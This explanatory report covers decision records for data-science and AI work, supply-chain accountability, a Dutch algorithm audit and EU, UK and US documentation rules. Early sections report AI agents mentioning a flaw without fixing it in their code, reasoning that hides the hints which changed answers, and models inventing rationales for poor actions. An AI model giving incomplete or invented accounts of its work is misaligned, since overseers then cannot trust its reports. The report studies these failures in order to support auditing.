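The table shows how often five newer models mentioned this problem in their explanation but failed to deal with it in their code, when the prompt gave no hint about it.

| Setting | Problem mentioned but not fixed |
|---|---|
| Child welfare | 86 of 150 responses (57 percent) |
| Healthcare | 60 of 150 (40 percent) |
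| Employment | 21 of 150 (14 percent) |

Some of these responses disclosed that the code predicted outcomes under past decisions, but a manager who skimmed the explanation might still assume that the agent had solved the problem. When the prompt specified what to predict, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 percent of responses had suitable code. A record that left out the prompt would therefore omit one of the main causes of the result.

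### Is an agent's stated reason the real one?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 percent to 89.9 percent, depending on the model. For hints about the user's opinion, the rate across all the models was 53.9 percent.

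An agent that picks a fairness measure because the prompt revealed the client's preference might likewise give a purely technical reason. Young used exam questions, so the rates may not apply to data analysis. But the rates vary enough between models that a team should check a stated reason before trusting it.

One way to check whether an agent's stated reason produced its decision is to change the reason and see whether the decision changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) reports a case in which researchers forced an agent to begin its reasoning by denying that people cause climate change. Its final answer was almost the same as before, which suggests the written reasoning had not produced the answer. A more charitable reading is that the agent noticed the false premise and recovered from it. A data team could run a similar test. If an agent says it deleted some records because incomes were missing,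 the team can fill in the incomes and see whether the agent still deletes them.

### Who writes and signs an AI-drafted entry?

Language models can also draft the decision records. Zhang and Peng propose a format that gives an objective, a decision and a rationale for each step of an analysis. A model can fill in this format from an existing report and rate its confidence in each step as low, medium or high. The rating covers only whether the draft matches the report, so a false reason copied accurately from the report could still get a high rating.

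A person can also write the entries in this format and have a language model turn them into code. In one example, an entry sets the marital status of everyone under 20 to "never married" because this is almost certainly true at that age. Readers can add alternatives to any step, and the software runs every combination. Writing the reason before the code exists makes it harder to invent one that fits the result.

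A language model that drafts entries after the work is done may supply a plausible reason where none existed, especially if the request implies that there was a good one. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a test of this risk in which a language model has to explain 20 poor actions by an energy-control system, and the prompt presents each one as a deliberate choice. The paper cites earlier research that found such wording encourages rationalisation.

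It is safer to ask the model for the passage in which somebody gave the reason, and to accept "no reason recorded" as an answer. If no reason is recorded, the model can prompt the person who made the choice to give one. Bhat and colleagues describe a similar approach in the notebook tool Themisto, which drafts descriptions of code but prompts the data scientist to add text where the code produces output.

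A person has to sign the entry, because accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor who can face consequences. In the W3C vocabulary, one agent may act on behalf of a second agent, which in turn acts on behalf of a person. The person at the end of this chain who had the authority to choose differently should sign, even if someone else typed the prompt.

The person who signs an entry may not have decided much. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had randomly assigned preferences. The analysts followed these preferences in 86 percent of choices about things like the outcome measure and the target population. An entry should therefore state whether the person or the agent first proposed the chosen option.

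When ForkSCOPE prompts its user to settle questions of method, it records each answer as decided, defaulted or unknown. A manager who signs an entry marked "defaulted" is still responsible for the choice, but an auditor can see that nobody weighed the alternatives.

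## How do such records let one organisation hold another to account?

A decision log normally covers the work of one organisation, but a model often depends on several. Universities, for example, have bought exam-monitoring software built on Amazon's facial recognition service. Suppose the software fails to recognise a student and reports her for leaving her desk. She complains to the university, which only chose the software. The software company decided how close a match to require, and Amazon trained the recognition model but may not know that this university uses it. All three could keep good logs without the student ever finding out whose choice caused the mistake.

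In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) mention this software and call such an arrangement an "algorithmic supply chain". Several organisations, linked by the data flowing between them, contribute to producing, deploying and using a system. Usually none of them controls the whole chain, so Bovens's problem of many hands arises between organisations as well as inside them.

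### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see. A company generally knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but little about anyone further away. Assessing a system's risks requires knowing both how it was built and how people use it, and often nobody knows both. The horizon limits what a company can see both upstream and downstream. AutoServe, for instance, seldom heard what became of its leads.

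*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user of a system may not hear about a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential or not realise that it has created one, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' work is combined. Sharing existing records solves the first problem but not necessarily the others. For example, a data supplier might enter 0 when it does not know someone's income, and a model builder might read 0 as no income. Each choice looks harmless in its own log, so somebody has to compare the two entries to spot the mistake.

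According to Cobbe, Veale and Singh, organisations may not know whom they will have to answer to, and therefore what information to keep or in what form. Researchers also have a limited view, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence about which organisations depend on which others as relatively underdeveloped.

### Following a decision across company boundaries

In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose tracing decisions through the whole chain. Decision provenance is information about what went into a decision, what kind of decision it was and what effects it had. It covers choices made in both designing and running a system. People usually lose track of data once it passes to another organisation, so each party needs to record when it shared data, with whom, on what basis and under what conditions.

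Such records would let organisations trace the loan leads in both directions. A dealer who complained about a bad lead could trace it back to a version of the model, then to the list from which Max had deleted the people near the cut-off. If a supplier of credit scores found it had put a batch of people in the wrong range, it could trace the error forward to the models trained on that batch and the dealers who bought the resulting leads.

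Provenance records show how a system passed from one organisation to the next, and decision records give the reasons for the choices made at each step. To connect the two kinds of record, each organisation needs to cite the version number of whatever it received from the previous one. Cobbe, Veale and Singh consider datasheets and model cards of limited help here because they describe single points in a system's life rather than the connections between organisations.

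In their framework for reviewing automated decisions, Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records may reveal a problem but mislead reviewers about where it lies. If only one company in a chain writes down its doubts, an investigator may well conclude that the doubtful work happened there.

### When one company owns the other

Passi and Jackson write that poor documentation of discretionary work hinders "inter-organization accountability". However, DeepNetwork owned the companies its data science team worked for. If a subsidiary wanted to see a record, the parent company could tell the team to produce it.

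Colleagues in such a group can also rely on reputation. Passi and Jackson saw business teams trust results because they came from senior analysts and scientists. They also saw data scientists trust datasets from business analysts more than those from data engineers. Companies with no common owner are less familiar with each other's staff and may have secrets to protect from each other. The DeepNetwork study is therefore direct evidence only about accountability within a corporate group. Its findings could plausibly extend to unrelated companies, but those companies would need a contract or a legal power to get the same records.

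### What four forums need to know

Not everyone entitled to an account needs the same one. The table assumes that AutoServe deployed Max's model and sold the leads the model selected. A downstream user is an organisation that relies on a model's output but did not commission the model.

| Forum | Main question | Record it needs | What it can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client: AutoServe | Does the 76 percent apply to the people we want to find? | The decision record for the deletion and the log of trials | Ask for another version, refuse a pilot or end the project |
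| Downstream user: a dealer who buys leads | For which applicants should I not rely on the prediction? | A short statement of the model's limits, with notice of later changes | Check people near the cut-off by hand, complain to AutoServe or stop buying |
| External auditor | Does the log match what the team did, and did the team test reasonable alternatives? | The full log, with the exact code and data | Rerun the options and report what is wrong or missing |
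| Court or regulator | Did the company treat this applicant lawfully, and what did it know at the time? | The model version used that day, the dated entries behind it and the names of those who approved them | Depending on its powers, order disclosure or changes, award damages or impose a fine |

The dealer is in the weakest position because it has no contract with DeepNetwork and must ask AutoServe for the statement of limits. AutoServe can share the statement only if it has received it and has permission to do so.

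An auditor may need more than technical skill. Passi and Jackson distinguish audits that retrace the technical procedure, which require data science expertise, from audits in which different kinds of experts judge the work in its wider setting. Someone retracing Max's procedure could confirm that he deleted the leads and that precision was 76 percent, but only someone who knew the car-loan business would probably ask whether 500 was the right cut-off.

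For a court, the date of an entry matters as much as its content, because the date shows what the company knew at the time and what it learned only later. Dated entries can also be useful to the company's opponents, which may discourage people from writing them. The names in a record matter because a contract does not always settle who is responsible. AI service providers' contracts often describe them as "processors", which in EU data protection law means they act only on a customer's instructions. Cobbe, Veale and Singh point out that the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to the facts than to such labels. A record showing that AutoServe's analysts proposed the cut-off and that DeepNetwork's data scientist deleted the leads would be evidence of who decided what.

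### An audit of nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government carries out its policies, put this kind of accountability into practice in 2022 by assessing nine algorithms used by nine public organisations. It published an English summary, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, and a full report in Dutch, *Algoritmes getoetst*. The Court looked for risky cases, so the results do not represent the government as a whole.

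The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it limited each risk on a standard list and support the explanation with documents. At least two auditors assessed the answers. The organisation could then comment and supply more documents before the auditors finalised their verdict. If a safeguard was not effective, the auditors assumed the remaining risk was high unless the context or other measures justified a lower rating.

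Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. One of them helps send traffic fines to the right people by matching number plates with names and addresses. The agency that collects the fines gets this data from the national vehicle authority. The agency had a written agreement with the authority on service quality, and it regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. The auditors could therefore see what the authority had promised and whether the agency was checking.

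The National Office for Identity Data, by contrast, could not check whether its software for assessing the quality of passport photos still did what it was meant to do. An outside supplier had developed the software and managed it, and the contract contained no clear terms about the algorithm, which had become a black box to the agency.

This gap limited what the auditors could conclude about discrimination. They established that six of the nine algorithms did not use nationality or similar information, and that two needed it to determine whether people were entitled to a benefit. They could not establish whether the passport software used such information, because the agency itself did not know which variables the supplier used. The Court of Audit could therefore only warn of a risk that the software might, for example, reject photos of people of a certain nationality more often.

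A similar problem arose with an algorithm for awarding financial support to businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The responsible agency used its experience from earlier rounds to improve the algorithm, but the auditors found no analysis of the differences between what businesses had applied for and what they received. So it remained unclear whether the agency had granted and rejected the right applications.

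The auditors could inspect the models and generally explain in outline how they worked, so technical complexity was rarely the obstacle. Even the passport software had a fairly simple job. In October 2022 the government told parliament, in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, that the software checks the size and position of the head, partly by looking at contrasts between pixels. The answer did not include error rates for different groups of people, so the question about discrimination remained open.

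### What happened after the audit

All six algorithms that fell short stayed in use. In its formal reply, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), the Dutch interior ministry said it had asked the organisations' own technology, security and privacy officers whether keeping them in use was responsible. Based on their assessments, the ministry concluded that the risks were sufficiently under control for now.

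The identity office set requirements for its supplier and began checking that they were met. It also adopted a procedure that bars the supplier from changing the algorithm without the office's knowledge. The photo check now has an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, where the agency is listed as the National Authority for Identity Data.

The Court of Audit criticised the police for not checking their Crime Anticipation System for bias. The system forecasts where and when crime is likely. The police replied that it makes no decisions about individuals and that the auditors had applied the wrong privacy law. The Court called this reaction worrying and suggested that the responsible minister ask the police to deal with the risks.

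The government later gave parliament another explanation for the system's low marks. It said that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's measures as effective, and that most of the lower ratings concerned measures the police had taken but not recorded well enough. The government had an interest in the dispute. Even if its account is right, the auditors had no reliable way to tell whether an unrecorded test had been run.

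The audit is better evidence about contracts and test results than about decision logs. Its questions cover whether the organisation recorded the considerations behind its design and whether it justified its choice of hyperparameters (settings that control how a model learns), but neither point is among the 12 elements in the published overview of results.

The audit did not solve the wider problem either. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *Focus on AI in central government* that the government did not know whether many of its AI systems worked as intended.

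### How far Amsterdam opened its records

Amsterdam disclosed more about Smart Check than most organisations would. The system's public entry in the Algorithm Register was incomplete, but journalists at Lighthouse Reports received enough material to calculate error rates that the register omitted, and to find a bias against applicants with children that the city had not looked for.

The Dutch police had released less about their crime forecasts. After a freedom-of-information request, they decided in April 2021 to publish the list of variables and the pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps written for people rather than computers. A reader can use these to check whether nationality is an input, but not to work out whether the forecasts are fair, because that depends on the historical data. For example, if the police had patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, the data might exaggerate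 crime there.

Amsterdam's openness also had limits, because the city could not reproduce the split between training and test data. The journalists could publish their findings but could not order the city to act. The city had already abandoned the model by the time their accounts appeared in 2025.

### What to put in the contract

The identity office's trouble with its supplier began with the contract, which is also the cheapest place to prevent it. A client that commissions a model could ask for four things:

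- **Records on delivery:** the decision records and the log of trials come with the model, and new entries come with each update.
- **Notice of changes:** the supplier says what it intends to alter and why before it does so, which gives the client time to test the new version.
- **Inspection:** the client may examine the code and data behind an entry, and so may its auditor. An auditor hired by the client has no automatic right to enter the supplier's office.
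- **Permission to pass things on:** the client may give downstream users the model's known limits.

As Singh and colleagues note, EU data protection law already requires contracts with data processors to include some audit provisions. These provisions concern personal data and don't cover every modelling choice.

Small clients may find it hard to obtain such records. Cobbe, Veale and Singh write that large providers typically offer "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts, reserve the right to change or withdraw a service, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it. A provider with many customers loses little if one leaves, while that customer may have built its business on the service.

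A client in this position can still test the service on its own cases. A passport office could submit several hundred photos that its staff had already judged, compare the error rates for different groups, and repeat the test every month to catch unannounced changes. The office would learn how the software behaves but not why, and it should note in its own decision record that it asked for the supplier's reasons and did not get them.

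Suppliers also need information, because they cannot warn a customer about a risk without knowing how the customer is using the model. Cobbe, Veale and Singh suggest borrowing the "know your customer" checks common in financial services, which would help suppliers understand their customers' purposes before giving them access.

### Trade secrets and personal data

Suppliers often object that their methods are confidential. In an Australian case cited by Cobbe and colleagues, an applicant could not get information about how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to another company and was protected as intellectual property. The objection is stronger for some records than for others. A complete list of features and their weights might help a competitor copy a model, but the reason for deleting 22,000 leads probably would not.

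Disclosure works better in tiers than as all or nothing. The public might get the model's purpose, main inputs and known limits. The client would also get the decision records and the results for each group, and an auditor could see the code and data too. This roughly fits Dutch research cited by the Court of Audit, which found that citizens have relatively little need for technical details and mainly want to know about privacy, human control and why an algorithm is used.

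The most sensitive material need not leave the supplier's premises. An auditor can read the log there, choose which options to rerun and take away only the results. The auditor should make that choice because the supplier could pick options that make the model look good. The auditor also needs some assurance that nobody altered the log before the visit. The hashes described earlier can provide this without revealing anything useful about the log's contents.

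Personal data needs separate protection, and replacing names with totals is not always enough. Suppose that AutoServe receives a weekly report on the deleted leads. One week it covers 120 people with an average income of $3,000 a month. The next week it covers the same people and one more, and the average is $3,050. The newcomer's income must be

121 × 3,050 − 120 × 3,000 = 369,050 − 360,000 = 9,050,

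or $9,050 a month. Anyone at AutoServe who knew which lead the team had deleted that week would know what this person earned. The team could prevent this by rounding the averages or by reporting only when the group had changed by a larger number of people. An auditor who needs individual cases can examine them on site.

### After the supplier leaves

The Court of Audit lists the risk that outside experts will leave after developing an algorithm and take their knowledge with them. Written records reduce this risk only if the client can still access them. The simplest arrangement is for the supplier to give the client a complete copy before the final payment. If the supplier considers the records too sensitive, the two companies can deposit them with a neutral third party, which releases them if the supplier goes bankrupt or a court asks for them. Both companies should also keep the software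 needed to open the files.

The records should last as long as somebody might challenge a result, which can be much longer than the supplier's contract. When a Dutch official accepts a passport photo that the software advised against, the official's reason stays on file with the photo for 16 years, according to the government's answers to parliament. A reviewer could therefore read that reason years later, but to find out why the software objected, they would also need the supplier's records for the version that checked the photo.

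## Which rules require such records?

A law can require decision records from companies that would not agree to provide them under a contract. DeltaTribe, which wanted to know which dentists and vets would cancel a service, would have faced few such requirements. The rules are stricter when a model helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed requirements. Data protection law applies whenever an organisation uses personal data, and US regulators have long issued guidance on models in banking. Several of these rules require parts of a decision log, but none requires a complete one.

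### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main documentation duties fall on the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually the organisation that developed it. An organisation that uses the system is called a deployer. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk. AI can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

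Smart Check would probably qualify today, because the list also covers eligibility for public benefits. Amsterdam would have been both provider and deployer. Max's model, which sorted people by credit score, would probably qualify too if AutoServe operated in the EU.

A provider may conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from most of the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, still requires the provider to document this assessment before the system goes on the market. National authorities can ask to see it.

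The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The reasons given in the preamble are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Systems already in use by then are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore launch a model in November 2027 and never have to produce the required file, as long as it made no significant change to the design. Keeping one would still be wise, since an authority might later ask how the lender knew that the design had not changed.

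### What the provider must write down

Article 10 of the AI Act regulates the data behind a high-risk system. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended wording. Under this wording, providers must manage their design choices, the collection and origin of data, and preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. They must also formulate their assumptions, particularly about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". One such assumption at AutoServe was that people with a credit score above 500 would get a loan.

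The duty to write these choices down comes mainly from Article 11. It requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, which the provider must finish before the system goes on the market and then keep up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents, as far as they apply to the system. The items closest to a decision record are:

- the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, including assumptions about the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used
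- what the system is designed to optimise for
- decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions for meeting the Act's requirements
- where the data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the metrics, why they are appropriate, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- accuracy for specific groups of people
- relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

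Under these rules, Amsterdam would have had to justify its metrics for Smart Check and probably the reweighting. Small and mid-sized companies may provide the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

Article 9 requires providers to test a system against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. A team that calculated several fairness measures and then adopted the one with the best score would probably break this rule. Someone reading the finished file could detect the breach only if the file reliably showed when the team chose the measure.

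The Act comes closest to requiring a true decision record in Article 4a, which concerns sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin or health. A provider may use such data to find and correct bias in a high-risk system only if it could not do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The provider must record why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough, so the record has to contain a choice, a reason and a rejected alternative. Article 4a already applies, and it also covers deployers and providers of other AI systems who use sensitive data in this way.

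### Who can see the file, and for how long

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An authority can demand whatever it needs to check compliance if it gives reasons. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documents through that authority. These provisions do not give rejected applicants a right to read the documentation.

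Deployers receive instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If AutoServe had bought Max's model under these rules, the instructions should have stated that the 76 percent accuracy figure did not apply to people with scores near 500. They would not have had to mention the other solutions he tried.

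The ten-year period starts when the system is launched, not when it helps make a decision. If a lender put a model into service in January 2028 and still used it in 2039, the period could have ended before the lender rejected any of that year's applicants. The duty to keep the documentation up to date may close this gap in practice, but a lender would be safer counting the ten years from the last day of use.

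Breaking these rules can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. The lower figure applies to small and mid-sized companies, so one with a turnover of €50 million would risk at most €1.5 million.

### The logs of a running system

The Act also requires "logs", but these differ from a decision log in that they record events while a system runs. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record these events automatically. For remote biometric identification, for example, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

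A log of this kind for Smart Check might have shown that an application scored 0.58 on a particular day. The reason for setting the threshold at 0.56 would belong in the technical documentation. A company that followed only Article 12 could store millions of log entries without explaining any of the choices made during development.

### What suppliers must provide

Providers often build on other companies' models, data or tools. Article 25 requires the provider and the supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

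A company can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If a bank buys a tool for predicting which customers will respond to advertising, then uses it to decide who gets a loan, the bank takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must give the bank sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it to test the system. The developer does not have to do this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system.

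These duties strengthen a client's position in contract negotiations, but a supplier could still object to sharing some records. Article 25 protects trade secrets, and the supplier could argue that the provider can comply without knowing about abandoned trials. A client that wants the supplier's decision records should therefore name them in the agreement.

### The standards are only partly ready

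Technical standards, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write for the EU, could eventually show providers what good documentation looks like. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission can cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard has met the legal requirements it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity".

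The standards work ran late, so CEN and CENELEC introduced a faster procedure, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft can skip the formal vote if a consultation of national members has a positive result. Any comments from the consultation are left for the next version.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the quality management standard, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became a harmonised standard on 14 October. Article 17, which covers quality management, requires written procedures for matters such as data management and record-keeping, and a framework that sets out who is responsible for what. A company can use the standard to organise its documentation, but must still decide which design choices are "key".

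CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, were still drafts open for comment in May 2026. *prEN 18282* is listed for publication in January 2027.

### What a compliant file could still leave out

The table compares the nine fields of a decision record with the closest requirements in Annex IV. The last column is an interpretation, because the duties do not apply yet and no court has ruled on them.

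| Field of a decision record | Closest requirement in Annex IV | What the file could still omit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Intended purpose; what the system is designed to optimise for | The specific question, such as how to treat people near a cut-off |
| Options | Trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements | Options rejected for other reasons, or never tried |
| Choice | Key design choices; data selection and cleaning | Choices that the provider does not consider "key" |
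| Reason | Rationale for key design choices; suitability of the metrics | Reasons for individual cleaning steps |
| Evidence at the time | Assumptions; test logs and reports | Informal comparisons, and what the team learned only later |
| Effect on results and people | Accuracy overall and for specific groups | How much a particular choice changed either figure |
| People | Signatures on test reports | Who made each choice, and who disagreed |
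| Code and data | System version; provenance of the data | The exact versions behind each choice |
| Reasons to reopen | Monitoring plan; relevant changes | The finding that would reopen a particular choice |

AutoServe's deleted leads show how this might work. A provider could write that it had removed records with ambiguous credit scores and achieved a precision of 76 percent on the test data. An authority could fairly object that this hides a limitation, because Annex IV also requires information about accuracy for specific groups. The provider would then have to add that nobody knew how well the model worked for people with scores near 500. But it could probably still leave out the failed attempts to keep those leads, and it might not mention that the cut-off was based partly on word of mouth.

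The phrase "test logs" might cover some failed attempts, since on a broad reading it includes every candidate model the team tested. A narrower reading, which seems more natural, covers only tests of the system the provider eventually released. Records of the other candidates would help a reader judge whether the best result was partly luck.

The Annex IV file also has a different purpose from a decision log. Providers write it to show that their system complies, so they have little incentive to include doubts or disagreements. A team can take most of what Annex IV requires about development from its decision log, but would struggle to reconstruct the log from the Annex IV file alone.

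### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers both low-risk and high-risk systems if they use personal data. Its accountability principle requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles, which include fairness, accuracy and using no more data than necessary. Amsterdam, for instance, had to be able to show why Smart Check needed to know how many addresses an applicant had registered. A decision record is a good way to show this, although the GDPR does not prescribe one or mention feature engineering or model selection.

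The ICO's *Documentation*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists the more specific duties. Article 30 of the GDPR requires a record of processing activities, essentially an inventory of what an organisation does with personal data, including the purposes, the types of data and the recipients. Under this rule, AutoServe's record would have shown that it used credit scores to select leads, but would not have needed to show that Max deleted one range of scores.

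Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects always requires one. The organisation has to describe the planned processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The assessment is therefore a natural place to explain why the team rejected an option that needed less data. But teams usually write it before they have made most of their modelling choices, so it can easily become outdated unless someone revises it.

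The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping these documents. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching the accountability principle, and half those amounts for failing to keep the processing record or carry out an impact assessment.

People affected by automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be acceptable to tell her how different personal data would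 have changed the result.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The judgment concerns the explanation of a result, not the history of the model. A lender could tell a customer that a higher income would have changed the outcome without explaining why its developers chose income as an input. But the lender must know which procedure it applied to her. If it has since replaced the model and kept no record of the earlier version, it may be unable to explain the result.

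### What the UK guidance adds

The ICO suggests more detailed records of the development process than the GDPR does. These include who determined a system's specifications, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The ICO also suggests that an organisation explain why it labelled data in a particular way and how it reduced bias by reweighting data or excluding features and their proxies. For Smart Check, these records would have covered the reweighting and the decision to leave out postal codes.

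The ICO also recommends explaining how and why a team chose its performance metrics and any "cost ratios". A cost ratio is the number of errors of one kind that a team will accept to avoid one error of the other kind. For example, if DeltaTribe had considered a missed leaver five times as bad as a false alarm, its cost ratio would have been 5 to 1. Writing down that number would have exposed the disagreement between its chief technology officer and the data scientists.

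These records are not compulsory. The ICO tells organisations to decide what they need to document, and says that a system recommending films needs less detail than one used in recruitment. In its guidance, it asks organisations to record rejected alternatives when they specify a system, but not for each later choice about data cleaning or modelling.

The guidance is also partly out of date. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which prompted the ICO's continuing review, rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions, so organisations should not rely on the guidance's summary of them. The advice on recording specifications, labels and metrics does not depend on those rules and remains a useful checklist.

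### Guidance for American banks

US bank regulators recognised the role of judgement in modelling well before the AI Act. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance widely known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote in its cover letter that model development "relies heavily on the experience and judgment of developers".

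The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) said that a sound development process would produce "documented evidence in support of all model choices", including assumptions and data. Banks were to identify, justify and document any proxies in their data. Whoever decided to use a model was also supposed to document the information behind its selection. The guidance noted that developers who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and advised banks to provide incentives.

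On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The table shows the changes that matter most for decision records.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Role of judgement** | Developers' experience and judgement greatly influence the choice of inputs and methods | The developer's judgement influences the design, inputs, assumptions and method |
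| **Record of choices** | Developers produce documented evidence for all model choices | Validators assess and document key choices, assumptions, qualitative judgements and data selection |
| **Alternatives** | Comparing them is a fundamental part of sound modelling | Comparing them is one of several tests a bank may run |
| **Section on documentation** | Three paragraphs, with duties for developers, users and validators | Two sentences on why documentation helps |
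| **Banks covered** | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| **Generative and agentic AI** | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The change in tone is clearest in the opening lines of the two documentation sections. The older section says that "without adequate documentation, model risk assessment and management will be ineffective", while the new one says only that adequate documentation "helps to support effective model risk management".

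The move from developers to validators could matter more than the shorter text. Validators check a model, generally before the bank first uses it. They can document the choices they find in a finished model, but by then the developer may have deleted the failed attempts and forgotten the reasons for some choices. The new guidance no longer states explicitly that developers should keep their own records, though it doesn't discourage them from doing so.

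The new guidance is not enforceable in itself, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The law firm Orrick compares the old and new texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). It reports that industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that the old guidance was being applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at small banks. Orrick also notes that a footnote preserves regulators' power to act against legal violations and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Regulators could therefore still act against a bank for unsafe practice if it lost heavily because nobody understood a model's assumptions, though not for the missing document itself.

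The exclusion of generative and agentic AI leaves a gap. Suppose a bank has an AI agent clean its data and build a conventional credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that made most of the choices. It states that the bank's general risk management should cover the agent, but gives no further detail. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, says that the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

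### A settlement over untested choices

Other laws can make records important even where no rule requires them. In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had not adequately tested its lending models for unfair effects. One input was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The company agreed to test its models, adopt written policies for them and report to her office.

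Choosing the college default rate as an input was a judgement call in feature engineering. The case was about discrimination and missing tests, not documentation, and a thorough record would not have made an unfair choice lawful. But a lender needs to show what it tested and when, which is difficult without dated records. An entry for the default rate would also have had a field for its effect on different groups, and an "unknown" there might have prompted someone to check.

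### The rules compared

The table lists each rule's requirements for recording choices. "No fixed period" means the organisation must decide how long it needs the record.

| Rule | What the record must or should cover | Main readers | Kept for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Key design choices, data selection and cleaning, trade-offs, metrics | National authorities | 10 years from launch | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
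| AI Act: sensitive data (Article 4a) | Why correcting bias required sensitive data, and why other data would not do | Data protection authorities | No fixed period | Law, already applies |
| AI Act: system logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Events while the system runs, not development choices | Providers, deployers and authorities | At least six months | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act: suppliers (Article 25) | Information the provider needs in order to comply | The provider of the high-risk system | As agreed | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
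| GDPR | Purposes, necessity and risks of using personal data | Data protection authorities; affected people can get an explanation | No fixed period | Law, already applies |
| ICO guidance | Rejected specifications, labelling, bias correction, choice of model and metrics | People affected by decisions, and the staff who explain them | No fixed period | Advice, under review |
| SR 11-7 | All model choices | Validators, managers and bank supervisors | No fixed period | Replaced in April 2026 |
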